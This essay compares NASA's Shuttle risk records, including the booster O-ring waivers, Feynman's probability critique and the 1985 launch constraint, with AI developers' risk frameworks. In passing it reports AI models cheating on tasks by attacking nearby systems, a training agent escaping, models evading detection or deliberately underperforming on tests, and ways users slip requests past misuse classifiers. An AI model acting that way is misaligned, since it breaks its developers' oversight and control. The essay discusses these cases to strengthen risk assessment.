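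An auditor who knew nothing about rubber seals could have caught this error by comparing the rating with the paragraph that explained it. The joint kept the R in its rating through the fifth Shuttle flight. After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the worst damage ever found on a primary O-ring in a joint between segments. Nobody mentioned it at the headquarters readiness review for the next flight.

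Tests in 1982 finally persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the second ring, and on 17 December they changed the rating to Criticality 1.

| Field | Booster joint, December 1982 |
|---|---|
| Part | Joints between segments of the booster case |
| Failure mode | Leakage |
| Causes | Both O-rings fail, or the first ring and the seal on the leak-test port fail |
| Worst effect | Loss of mission, vehicle and crew: hot gas burns through the metal and the case probably bursts |
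| Redundancy | Full when pressure first builds; doubtful in some cases once the joint has rotated |
| Criticality | 1 |
| Retention rationale | The design resembles the successful single-ring joint of the Air Force's Titan III rocket, and tests show that the first ring can seal despite the rotation |

Without its R, the joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, and the program needed a waiver. Maurice Parker, a Thiokol reliability engineer, had signed the form that started the reclassification. Marshall's control board, chaired by Lawrence Mulloy, approved the change on 21 January 1983. Glynn Lunney, then the Level II program manager, had written agreement from some offices at Johnson and approved the change after a phone call with Mulloy. He did not convene the Program Requirements Control Board, which reviewed such changes, although its representatives signed the document. At headquarters,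 Michael Weeks approved the waiver on 28 March, a week before the sixth flight, STS-6, lifted off on 4 April. Aldrich and Richard Kohrs, who had worked on the waiver, told investigators that NASA had approved it so that STS-6 could fly, but Weeks denied any connection.

A board meeting would have given someone the chance to question the rationale, which had several weaknesses. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the argument for flying on one working ring, included a test result suggesting that the second ring would stay seated after all. That contradicted the reason for the new rating. The National Research Council later noted that the rationale included 1,076 successful tests of Titan joints and five Shuttle flights without a leak, but omitted the differences between the Titan and Shuttle joints, the erosion seen in both programs, and a failure in one of the booster's burst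 tests. Nobody updated the rationale to include the damaged rings that came back after 1982.

An estimate of what the alternative would require also belongs in such an entry. Glenn Eudy, who had been Marshall's chief engineer for the motor, guessed in his testimony that a redesign in 1979 would have taken about two years, because the factory was already making cases. He said that cost and schedule had not influenced his technical judgment. If the entry had included his estimate, the managers who signed the waiver would have known roughly how much time they were saving by accepting the risk.

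### Managers kept counting on the backup

The new rating did not change what managers believed about the joint. Judson Lovingood of Marshall told the Commission that the second ring would fail as a backup only if the parts fit unusually loosely and the first ring failed after roughly the first 170 milliseconds of ignition. Mulloy and George Hardy, his predecessor as booster manager, also thought the backup would work except in the worst case of loose fit. Lunney said he had approved the waiver assuming there would be two seals most of the time. When William Rogers, the Commission's chairman, told him this sounded almost contradictory, Lunney replied that removing the R meant only that the joint did not always have a backup.

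His reading is defensible, because criticality ratings describe the worst case, and a backup that usually works can still lose its R. But Lunney also said he knew of no experience showing that the second ring worked, and neither the list nor the waiver explained that managers expected it to fail only when the parts fitted loosely. Anyone who read the paperwork would have concluded that the joint had one dependable seal, but the people who approved it were counting on two. Their analysis also covered only the hardware's dimensions, and nobody considered how temperature might affect the rubber's ability to spring back.

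The Commission also found that several documents used to track O-ring erosion at Thiokol and Marshall still called the joint 1-R long after the rating changed. Some Thiokol staff said they had not been notified of the change, although the signatures and distribution lists suggest that the company had copies. A reclassification therefore needs a list of every document that cites the old rating, and someone responsible for correcting each one. AI developers have the same task when they move a model to a higher risk level, because staff may have based access rules and monitoring on the lower one.

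### The list grows

At the time of the Challenger accident, the Critical Items List contained 2,369 items rated 1 or 1R. By November 1987 NASA put the number at 4,686. The count nearly doubled because NASA had ordered a complete reanalysis under new rules, not because the Shuttle had become twice as dangerous. The new rules counted identical components separately and included pressure vessels for the first time. In the main engines' turbomachinery, the count rose from 8 to 67.

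The reanalysis found failure modes that engineers had missed, and independent contractors checked the work. But the council saw little sign that the reanalysis determined what NASA repaired, because the agency had chosen most of its redesigns before the analysis was complete. The council also criticized NASA for formally treating all Criticality 1 and 1R items as equal. Before Challenger, the Orbiters had 56 Criticality 1 failures in flight, none of which led to the worst case. Senior managers who must give thousands of items equal attention will have less for the few that are likely to kill someone.

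The council also found no consistent standard for granting waivers. In the meetings its members observed, a waiver seemed to pass if nobody asked for further work on the item, with no formal step to approve or reject it. Many staff regarded updating the rationales as routine bookkeeping.

Fifteen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 5,396 entries on the list. Of these, 4,222 were rated 1 or 1R, and 3,233 of those had waivers. More than 36 percent of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The waiver database was so awkward that only the most expert users could search it effectively.

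The list included the Shuttle's heat shield, and a separate hazard report covered debris strikes like the one that destroyed Columbia. The Board called that report "ineffectual as a decision aid", yet nobody challenged it at the readiness review for the Shuttle flight just before Columbia's last. NASA had listed the hazards behind both of the two Shuttle accidents, so a longer list would not have prevented either one.

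### What AI developers list

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a public risk register is its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It covers severe harms, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in one incident. OpenAI sorts these risks into four categories and describes three capability tiers for three of the categories. The table summarizes the upper two tiers.

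| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Removes obstacles that keep small groups from attacking on a large scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a stated goal |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological one without a person |
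| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long tasks and reliably evades detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | None set | None set |

OpenAI has not set tiers for manipulation because it considers its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory too. The company acknowledges that nobody can fully study the nuclear risk outside a classified setting.

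Unlike the booster entry, this register lists effects but no parts. A model that helps a novice make a known pathogen has not broken down, and may be doing exactly what its training rewarded. The register is therefore closer to NASA's hazard analysis, which also began with the danger. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also build their frameworks around dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's safety cases are closest to NASA's retention rationales, since both are arguments for accepting a known danger.

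Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to work in a similar order. They identify the severe risks their model could pose, write scenarios for how each might happen, analyze the risks, and decide whether they are acceptable. OpenAI's framework follows this order. The company looks for risks through model tests, outside research, expert advice, experience with earlier models, monitoring after release and investigations of incidents. This is a good range of sources, but NASA's Johnson Space Center also used astronaut debriefings and a hotline for individual concerns. An AI developer could easily copy both by interviewing testers and taking anonymous reports from staff.

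If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until it has added safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. The justification it must write for an acceptable risk serves the same purpose as a retention rationale. The booster entry needed conditions like those that would void OpenAI's justification. If Thiokol had written in December 1982 that its argument would no longer hold once any O-ring came back eroded, anyone checking would have found that this had already happened on the second flight.

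OpenAI's six-month check on whether its reports need updating is also much stricter than NASA's practice with old waivers. Its one weakness is an exemption that lets the company skip updating a report if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Releases can be delayed, so the exemption should expire if the new model is not out within that month.

Outsiders can read OpenAI's categories, tiers and rules for accepting risk. They also get a system card for a particular model, but OpenAI does not explicitly promise to publish the full justification or the conditions that would void it. The closest equivalent to a Critical Items List would be the Safeguards Report, which is internal. The public can therefore see which dangers OpenAI looks for, but has much less information about which safeguard it relies on against each danger or what happens if that safeguard fails.

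### An entry for a misuse classifier

NASA's format could fill that gap. The example below is invented. It concerns a misuse classifier, a separate program that reads users' requests and a model's answers and blocks those that would help someone make a weapon. The model is rated High for biological capability.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Classifier that screens requests and answers about biological weapons |
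| Failure mode | Lets a dangerous answer through |
| Causes | A user disguises the request or splits it across conversations; the request is in a language the classifier handles badly; staff loosen the settings to reduce false alarms; the classifier goes down and traffic passes unchecked |
| Worst effect | A novice gets the help needed to make a known pathogen, and many people die |
| Redundancy | The model's own training to refuse; monitoring of accounts after the answer |
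| Criticality | 1, until tests show that the refusals stop attacks that beat the classifier |
| Retention rationale | Results of attack tests, including every successful attack; the rate of missed requests by language; past outages; the cost of stricter settings to legitimate biologists |
| Conditions that void it | Retraining of the model or classifier; a change in settings; a new tool for the model; a published method of attack that works |
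| Owner and date | A named person, and the date of the last review |

The redundancy field needs the most care. A developer might rate this classifier 1R because the model has also learned to refuse dangerous requests. But a disguise that gets a request past the classifier may also get it past the model, just as joint rotation both strained the first O-ring and loosened the second. Testers could check this by collecting the attacks that got past the classifier and trying them on the model with the classifier switched off. If the model refused nearly all of them, it would be a real backup and the 1R rating would be justified. If it answered most of them, the register would list two safeguards when the company had only one.

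Account monitoring is harder to rate because it protects against some attacks and not others. It cannot take back an answer that a user has already read, so it is no backup against a single dangerous reply, but it may still stop someone who needs weeks of help. The developer could write a separate entry for each case, so that success against prolonged misuse does not count as protection against a single dangerous reply.

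The entry also makes an ordinary commercial pressure visible. A strict classifier annoys paying customers by blocking harmless questions about biology, so somebody will eventually propose loosening it. Because the entry lists the classifier's settings among the voiding conditions, that person would have to reopen the rationale before changing them.

### Whether an AI model has parts to list

An engineer might object that this format suits a classifier but not the model behind it. A Shuttle has drawings and part numbers, but a model consists of billions of numerical values set by training, and no designer assigned a function to any one of them. Nobody can list the failure of a particular value and trace its effect on the public, the way an engineer can trace the effect of a failed Shuttle part on the crew.

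That is true of the model itself, but a company releases a model inside a system that does have parts, including classifiers, monitors, network filters, account checks and the procedure for shutting the model off. The network filters, the monitors and the shutdown procedure all mattered when a training agent at OpenAI got out in September 2026. An entry for the shutdown procedure would have needed a figure for how long a shutdown takes.

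For the model, developers can list functions instead of components, such as refusing to help with weapons or staying within the permissions a user has granted. Testers can describe how each function might fail without knowing which of the model's parameters would cause the failure. NASA's contractors also began with functional units. But NASA never applied the method to software, so it offers no worked example, and the council could only recommend that it explore whether this was feasible.

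A list of functions will still be incomplete. The shape and material of a steel strut limit the ways it can break, whereas a language model can produce almost any text. Flattery, for example, was not among the failures OpenAI tested for before its April 2025 update. Listing parts one at a time also misses dangers that arise from how they interact. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized NASA for this after the program stopped requiring its contractor to analyze hazards across the whole Shuttle. AI developers should therefore keep their lists of harms and add entries for the safeguards and functions meant to prevent those harms.

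A register also needs entries from people who notice something they cannot yet classify. The expert testers' unease about the April 2025 update could have been listed as an open item, with the failure mode and cause left blank. Someone would then have had to fill in those fields or explain in writing why the launch could go ahead without them.

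## Stating the risk in words or in numbers

NASA's criticality ratings graded only how bad a failure would be, so the people approving a launch could not tell from them how likely the failure was. Two parts could both be Criticality 1 even if one was a thousand times more likely to fail. The people who built and ran the Shuttle also disagreed by a factor of about a thousand on the chance of losing a whole Shuttle.

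Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, wrote about this disagreement in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

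### How each side reached its figure

A count of past failures supported the higher figure. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. His count included the first few flights of new designs, when engineers are still finding mistakes, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. Careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle also had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure on each flight.

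NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. A February 1985 NASA safety analysis claimed that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether this meant that success was nearly certain or that it ought to be. The analysis also said that crewed programs relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probability, and attributed this to their history of success. Feynman saw a contradiction in appealing to history while refusing to count failures. He also asked why, if NASA relied on judgment, its managers' judgment differed so much from its engineers'.

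The engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, and NASA's engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. The managers above them claimed 1 in 100,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman made his own estimate in steps anyone can repeat. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise, or one in 500 engine flights, since each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission. The Shuttle had three engines, but some failures would affect only one, and it could abort safely on the other two. He therefore took 1 in 500 as the lowest believable chance of losing a mission to an unknown engine fault.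 Known but unsolved faults added to that risk.

Small differences in risk per flight add up over a program. If the chance of a loss is *p* on every flight and the flights are independent, the chance of at least one loss in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 25 flights, that chance is about 22 percent using the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and about 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000, using the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

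Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The 24 safe flights before it could hardly settle the argument between engineers and managers, because even if the engineers were right, the chance of such a run was 79 percent. The loss was much stronger evidence against the managers' figure, which implied only a 1-in-4,000 chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights.

### Risk matrices and probabilistic risk assessment

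NASA's simplest tool for combining a hazard's likelihood and severity is a matrix, a grid with one measure on each axis. Staff put each hazard in a cell, and those that are both likely and severe get the most attention. A matrix is quick to fill in and easy to read in a meeting.

But nobody can calculate a total risk from the matrix, because it gives likelihoods in words. Suppose a program has 200 hazards in the cell for "catastrophic but very unlikely." The matrix looks the same whether "very unlikely" means 1 in 100,000 per flight for each hazard, which makes the combined risk about 1 in 500, or 1 in 1,000, which makes it about 18 percent.

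Probabilistic risk assessment is a method for calculating that total. According to the NASA slides *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, analysts use it to determine what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. They start from a mishap, such as a leak, and draw branches at each point where a safeguard could work or fail. They give each branch a probability, multiply the probabilities along every path that ends in disaster, and add the results.

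Multiplying failure probabilities can badly understate the risk when failures share a cause. If each of two O-rings fails on 1 flight in 100 and the failures are unrelated, both fail together on 1 flight in 10,000. But if cold weather stiffens both at once, the true figure could be close to 1 in 100, and multiplying would make the joint look about a hundred times safer than it is.

NASA had neglected these calculations since the Apollo program. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* says the agency preferred to get reliability from good design, and lists wider use of probabilistic assessment among the lessons of the accident. The Shuttle program did adopt it, at first to compare possible upgrades, such as an electric power unit, and later also for flight readiness reviews and decisions during flights, according to the abstract of *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*. The abstract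 also stresses that managers need to see the assumptions, limitations and uncertainty along with the result.

### What NASA calculated afterwards

Near the end of the program, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's risk model, which by then drew on 30 years of flights, to calculate the risk at important points starting with the first launch. collectSPACE reported that NASA's study found a 1 in 9 chance of catastrophe on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. Orr (2015), in a review of Shuttle software errors, cites Hamlin's paper for a figure of 1 in 12 on the first flight. By either account, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been too low by a factor of about ten.

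The table applies the same formula to all three estimates, using collectSPACE's figures for the last row.

| Estimate of the risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers: 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.025% |
| Engineers: 1 in 100 | 79% | 22% |
| NASA's later study: 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 7% | 94% |

If the later study is right, NASA was lucky to reach the 25th flight. The analysts knew in hindsight which parts had failed, so even a careful team could not have calculated the same figures in 1981. The figures also depend on the model's assumptions about thousands of parts, and are too uncertain to report even to one decimal place.

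Hamlin also found that the risk fell unevenly as NASA gained experience. It barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and it dropped in steps after the Challenger and Columbia accidents exposed them. It could also rise when NASA gave up safety margin for better performance. By the end, the program had cut the risk by almost a factor of ten, which implies odds of roughly 1 in 100 for the last flights. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

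Earlier official estimates were more optimistic. Soon after Challenger, a study for NASA by Science Applications International Corporation put the chance of an accident at 1 in 78, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. When NASA asked it to account for later improvements, the firm revised its estimate to 1 in 248. Hamlin's analysis suggests that the Shuttle never became that safe, even in its final years.

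### OpenAI's "cannot rule out" and "Critical"

OpenAI's two capability thresholds, High and Critical, describe what a model can do but don't include a probability that it will cause harm. They are meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 2025 framework dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings because staff had not been using them to make decisions.

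On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that the Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and the opinions of experts.

This phrase describes how much the testers knew about the model. It would have been true whether they put the chance of Critical capability at 5 percent or 90 percent. It was still useful, because OpenAI acted on the doubt without waiting for proof. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and monitored every use of the model as an agent.

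By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to drop the hedge. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

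This is much better evidence than NASA's managers had for their estimate of 1 in 100,000. The definition still left room for judgment. One way to meet the threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's post describes successes against two, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI interpreted the definition cautiously, so the loose wording did no harm. But a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could argue that two systems are not "many."

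The decision to release depended on a vaguer standard. On the same day, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the Critical finding when the company released the model two days later. OpenAI also gave figures for individual safeguards. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1 in 12 requests therefore got past Astra's own refusals, leaving the other safeguards to stop them.

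In another test, OpenAI gave each model very hard tasks and the opportunity to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. A zero is more reassuring after more tests. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. That means up to 10 percent after 30 clean tests and up to 0.1 percent after 3,000. Even a very low rate would apply only to the conditions tested, as OpenAI acknowledges.

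None of these figures gives the chance of severe harm with all the safeguards in place, which is what "sufficiently minimize" refers to. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it does not state a level of assurance. An approver who accepts a residual risk of 1 in 50 and another who insists on 1 in 50,000 could both say they had followed the rule.

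### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic rates the risk itself in words, both in system cards and in longer risk reports that cover several months. One risk it rates is misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions and contributes to a catastrophe.

Anthropic called this risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. For its next major model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models," and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rated the risk "very low" but higher than for earlier models in the same line. Claude Opus 5 received the same "very low" rating on 24 July. *Claude Opus 5*, by the newsletter author thezvi, quotes the fuller wording, which puts the model's risk above that of every model released before Mythos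 Preview.

Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the increases. But the phrases only rank models against one another without giving probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tripled. The two labels are also easy to confuse. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had called the alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section.

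The risk rating for Opus 5 depended largely on a comparison with Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already rated very low. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying traits. This shortcut is reasonable if the first rating was sound, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. The booster joint's retention rationale likewise depended on how similar the joint was to the Titan's.

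Three weeks later, in its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An auditor should then have asked whether Opus 5's rating was still valid.

The essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how Anthropic argued for the new rating. The company claims that its models are not misaligned beyond trying to do well at the task they are given, and that it has seen no hidden misalignment. It also thinks severe misalignment is very unlikely to be both widespread and unknown, partly because it assumes that earlier, less capable models behaved similarly after similar training. Anthropic admits two gaps in this argument. A model that deliberately does badly on tests is hard to catch, and the company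 had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one incident involving Mythos 5.

Readers can follow and dispute each of these claims, which makes the argument more useful than the rating at the end. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* disputes the argument for an earlier model whose risk Anthropic had also rated very low. It doubts that the tests measured what they were supposed to, notes that a model may realize it is being tested, and objects that the models acting as judges were very similar to the one they were judging. It concludes that the reassurance went further than the evidence, but not that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

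The August report also shows that a one-word rating can stay the same while confidence in it falls. The rating for AI that automates research stayed at "low," but Axios quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment" because its most concrete tests could no longer register improvements. With a numerical rating, the company might have kept its best estimate and widened the range around it. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons had also worsened retroactively after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier. The earlier rating had assumed better protection than the company had.

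### What "low" could mean over 20 releases

Suppose "low" means a 1 in 100 chance that a release leads to a catastrophe. Over 20 releases, the formula used for the Shuttle gives about an 18 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. If "low" means 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 2 percent. Many people would accept the second risk but refuse the first, though "low" could describe either. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are dated eight weeks apart, with two more cards in between. At that rate, Anthropic would reach 20 releases in about a year.

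The calculation assumes that the releases are independent, which is doubtful. Models from one company share training methods and safeguards, so one hidden flaw could affect many of them. If the risk per release stays the same, shared flaws make at least one failure somewhat less likely than the formula suggests, but several failures at once more likely. The example also treats a new model and a minor update as equally risky. An actual estimate would have to assign each release its own risk and account for how long the model is in use, since a model available for two years has more chances to cause harm than one withdrawn after a month.

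### When numbers mislead

The best reason to distrust numbers is that people can make them up, as NASA's managers seem to have done. An AI developer has even more trouble finding an honest figure because it has no equivalent of Ullian's 2,900 rocket flights. No one can count past catastrophes caused by similar models, and a new model may be able to do things its predecessors could not. If an expert guesses 1 in 1,000, people may leave out the expert's doubts as they pass the guess up the company, until an executive treats it as a measurement.

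Numbers based on real data can mislead too. On an earlier flight, 51-C, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three." Feynman argued that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. Officials also had a formula that predicted the erosion, but the data ranged from half to twice the predicted values.

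The engines' turbine blades had a similar history. The original rule allowed a part to run for half as long as two samples had lasted without failing. After blades started cracking, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the earliest point at which inspectors had found cracks. Defenders of the limit called it conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that is 1,900. Feynman replied that two other turbines that had run for 3,800 seconds or more had 17 cracked blades between them. The cracks found at 1,375 seconds could also have started at any time after the previous inspection, at 1,100 seconds, but a reviewer who saw only the limit would have thought it precise and prudent.

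Still, Feynman could expose these mistakes because NASA had written the numbers down. He could compare 1 in 100,000 with the history of other rockets and ask what the safety factor was measuring. If the managers had written "very low" instead, nobody could have shown that they were wrong, because unlikely accidents sometimes happen. The engineers might have signed the same words, and the record would not have shown that they disagreed with the managers.

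### Asking for odds that someone can check

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they can express these estimates in words, as a matrix or as figures. The tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, are descriptions of capability. A developer can therefore comply without giving a numerical probability that outsiders could later compare with what happened.

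A better rule would require a range, the evidence behind it and the company's preferred word. "Low, meaning between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 over the next six months" is a very uncertain estimate, but it gives the person accepting the risk a worst plausible figure. If reviewers disagree, the record should keep each person's range, because averaging the Shuttle engineers' and managers' estimates would have hidden how far apart they were, which was the most important fact about them.

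Companies can also practice estimating risk on events that happen often enough to count. Before a release, staff could estimate the chance that an outsider will get past the misuse classifier within a month, that a safeguard will be off for a day without anyone noticing, or that an agent will leave its test environment. If they give 20 such events a 10 percent chance each, about two should happen. If eight happen, whoever approves the next release should not rely on the same people's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

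## Recording a known problem in the 1985 booster launch constraint

When a flight exposes a fault, reviewers have to decide whether to fly again before anyone has fixed it, and who needs to know. NASA's strictest tool for this was the launch constraint. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed one because a seal had failed in flight. By his own account, he waived it for every launch up to and including Challenger's last. The constraint never delayed a flight, although everyone who dealt with it told investigators that the problem was serious.

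### What inspectors found in June 1985

NASA called the joints between the booster's case segments field joints because crews assembled them at the launch site. The nozzle joint attached the exhaust nozzle to the bottom of the case. Both kinds of joint had a primary and a secondary O-ring, and engineers relied on putty to keep the hot gas away from the rings.

Flight 51-B lifted off on 29 April 1985. When Thiokol took apart its left nozzle joint in Utah on 25 June, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded the primary ring by 0.171 inch and that the ring had never sealed. The secondary ring had held, but it had eroded by 0.032 inch. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, states that Marshall had told an earlier readiness review that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch.

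That limit came from a physical argument. Gas broke through a hole in the putty and struck the ring as a jet, which stopped once the gas had filled the small space in front of the ring and the pressure had evened out. The argument assumed that the ring sealed. On 51-B, gas blew past the primary ring and had a second space to fill, so the jet lasted longer and cut deeper.

Mulloy defended the calculation at the last hearing of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), on 2 May. He called it "absolutely correct" for a ring that seals, but withdrew the word "absolutely" when Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, objected. He also said the erosion of a secondary ring was a new event that Marshall "certainly did not understand."

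Headquarters knew about the failure almost at once. One of its propulsion engineers was in Utah for the inspection, and three days later a memo went to Michael Weeks, who had approved the 1983 waiver for the field joint's unreliable backup seal. The memo attributed the failure to a weak leak check and reminded Weeks that Thiokol had not yet answered a request from the year before about O-ring erosion.

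### One rule, two problem reports

Marshall tracked faults in a database called the Problem Assessment System. A September 1980 memo defined launch constraints broadly, as all "open problems coded Criticality 1, 1R, 2, or 2R." A constraint could be lifted only if the problem was resolved or there was sufficient rationale, such as a different configuration, to conclude that it "will not occur on the flight vehicle." Resolving a problem required finding a way to prevent it from recurring and establishing when the fix would take effect.

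Marshall had opened a report on the field joint in February 1984, after flight 41-B came back with a charred primary ring. NASA had rated that joint Criticality 1 for more than a year, so under the 1980 memo the problem became a constraint as soon as Marshall opened the report. On 8 March, however, staff wrote that erosion could occur on future flights, to a depth of at most 0.090 inch. In the laboratory, a ring with a simulated 0.095 inch of erosion had still sealed. The staff concluded that the problem was "not a constraint to future launches."

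The rule required grounds to believe that the problem would not happen again. The entry included a prediction that it might, and gave grounds instead for believing that the joint would survive the damage, with a margin of 0.005 inch. Field joints flew on that basis for almost two years.

The nozzle joint got its own report on 10 July 1985, this time with a launch constraint covering flight 51-F and the next five flights. One Marshall document describes the constraint as applying to all O-ring anomalies, but nobody added it to the field joint's report, where the entry for launch constraints was still "none."

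Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not constrained the field joint at the same time. He said he had not really thought about it, but damage to a secondary ring had seemed more serious than any earlier damage. Ride pointed out that if the erosion analysis had failed for one joint, the similar analysis for the other joint was suspect too. Mulloy answered that the ring on 51-B had probably been unable to seal from the start, and that a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch had missed this because the putty hid the leak. Crews were already leak-checking the field joints at 200 pounds per square inch.

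This was a reasonable explanation of the 51-B failure, but it left the constraint on the nozzle joint, which had the better backup seal. In August, Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that the secondary ring would seal in a nozzle joint but might not seal if the primary leaked in a field joint, the type that later failed on Challenger.

### What it meant to waive the constraint

William Rogers, the Commission's chairman, tried to learn at the hearing what a constraint had required Mulloy to do. Mulloy said they had to "address the observations" at the readiness review. Rogers asked whether that meant thinking about them. Mulloy said no, it meant presenting data on whether the latest damage was within previous experience and whether the earlier reasons for flying still held.

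Mulloy agreed with Rogers that he both imposed the constraint and lifted it. To lift it, Marshall's quality staff first checked that the review discussed every open problem. Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor under Mulloy, then explained to him why the next flight could go ahead. Mulloy accepted the explanation, and someone in Wear's office initialed the problem report to show that the constraint was lifted for that flight.

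The entry for 51-F shows the kind of evidence Mulloy relied on. A leak check confirmed that the secondary ring was seated. In small-scale tests with hot gas, nozzle rings had survived erosion of 0.125 inch. A revised calculation, which now allowed for a primary ring that never sealed, put the maximum erosion of the secondary ring at 0.075 inch. The secondary ring on 51-B had eroded by 0.032 inch. Mulloy also expected the change to a 200-pound leak check to prevent a repeat of the 51-B failure.

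The new check had a drawback that Marshall and Thiokol both knew about. Technicians pumped air into the space between the two rings. At 200 pounds the air always broke through the putty if the primary ring leaked, so the putty could no longer mask a bad ring. But air that got past the ring before it seated could also leave holes in the putty, and hot gas came through such holes in flight. Keel read out a count for the nozzle joints. O-ring trouble had appeared on one of the eight flights checked at 50 pounds, five of the eight checked at 100, and seven of the eight checked at 200. Mulloy replied that the putty and the way crews applied it had changed over the same period, so nobody could draw a conclusion from pressure alone. Wear added that engineers at both organizations had tried to separate the causes and failed.

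The count did not prove the cause, as Mulloy said, but it was still a reason to doubt a waiver that treated the higher pressure as the solution. The Commission's flight history shows that the damage continued after each waiver.

| Flight | Launch | What inspectors found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Signs of heat on the primary ring of one nozzle joint |
| 51-I | 27 August | Erosion in two places on one nozzle joint's primary ring |
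| 51-J | 3 October | No damage |
| 61-A | 30 October | Erosion in one nozzle joint; gas past the primary ring in two field joints |
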